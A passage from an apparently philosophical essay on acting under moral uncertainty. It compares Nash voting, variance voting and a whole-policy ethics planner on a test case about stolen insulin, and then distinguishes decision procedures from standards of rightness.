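With one trolley, each theory spends all its votes, so Nash voting produces the same majority rule as Kira's separate votes. With two, a theory with little at stake at the first can save votes for the second, which recovers part of the trade that Kira missed without anyone having to specify it in advance. Variance voting accounts for the stakes even with one trolley, because it averages the spread over all the situations the agent encounters instead of rescaling the theories at every choice. But the doomsday option widens the utilitarian spread more than the deontological one, just as the rat research did for Abdullah's grants.

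The agent's policy is still incomplete in the sense that matters for moral learning, because with any given set of credences, the agent acts as if they will never change. Ecoffet and Lehman train it on many sets of credences so that its designers can change them later without retraining it. Under variance voting, changing the credences may also change the exchange rates, because the spread of each theory's scores depends on how the agent behaves. Rates that shift with credences can lead to dominated plans. Ecoffet and Lehman leave building an agent that revises its own credences to future research.

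*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares whole policies instead of voting at each step. In its test case, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may turn out to need it. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he can act every ten minutes. The program first discards every policy that is worse than another on some moral consideration and better on none. It then evaluates each possible outcome of the remaining policies in hindsight. An outcome counts against a policy if, by some moral theory's standards, a different policy led to something better and could have been expected in advance to do so. The program chooses the policy with the fewest outcomes counted against it, weighted by probability.

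When Hal's welfare and Carla's have equal rank, Hal steals the insulin, and the complaint score is 0.109. Adding a theory that forbids stealing raises the score to 0.237, but he still steals. If that theory allows stealing with compensation, he leaves as much money as he can and the score falls to 0.147.

The problem has 286 combinations of state and time. Even two options in each would allow about 10^86 policies, but the program found only eight worth comparing and finished in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. Discarding dominated policies early can therefore save a lot of computation. Kolker and colleagues still expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. The method also ranks the theories instead of using credences, and the ranking never changes, so Hal doesn't learn anything about ethics while he waits.

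### Procedures and standards

Philosophers distinguish a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices, from a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging them. For example, a shortest route through a hundred towns exists even if no driver can find it, and a route that crosses the same bridge four times is probably poor by that standard. Similarly, the best complete policy could be the right standard for Kira's choices even if she can never compute it. The difficulty of computing it would then be an objection only to using complete policies as a decision procedure. Plant and Lloyd both defend bargaining in roughly this way.

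A standard can even imply that an agent should stop calculating. Szabo and Modgil's robot will lose both rooms to the fire if it deliberates for too long, so it should use a quicker method by any sensible standard.

Newberry and Ord reply that making one decision about everything "may be theoretically unimpeachable" but offers little or no practical guidance. But they also use this distinction between theory and practice to defend their parliament, suggesting that even if MEC is the better standard, people might get closer to the ideal by imagining a parliament than by trying to calculate expected choiceworthiness. They don't test this, and their prediction that Kira's parliament would choose the curry shows how uncertain such imagining can be.

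Their answer also overstates the problem, since a standard can guide someone who can't compute its verdicts. Kira knows that every undominated policy uses updated credences and constant exchange rates. So if she values animal welfare at one rate in March and another in April, she can tell that something is wrong without working out a policy.

She can't tell from this which rates to use, and here the answer has more force against bargaining than against MEC. With fixed rates and separable choices, Kira can approximate the standard's verdicts by looking at a small part of her life, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt require. If she overlooks a branch with a 1% chance of happening and 20 units at stake, she loses at most 0.2 units in expectation, and her other choices are unaffected. In a lifetime bargain, one overlooked choice can change the rates everywhere, as Jenny's job decision did. Even if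 a lifetime bargain is the right standard, Jenny can't tell whether her partial plan comes close to it.
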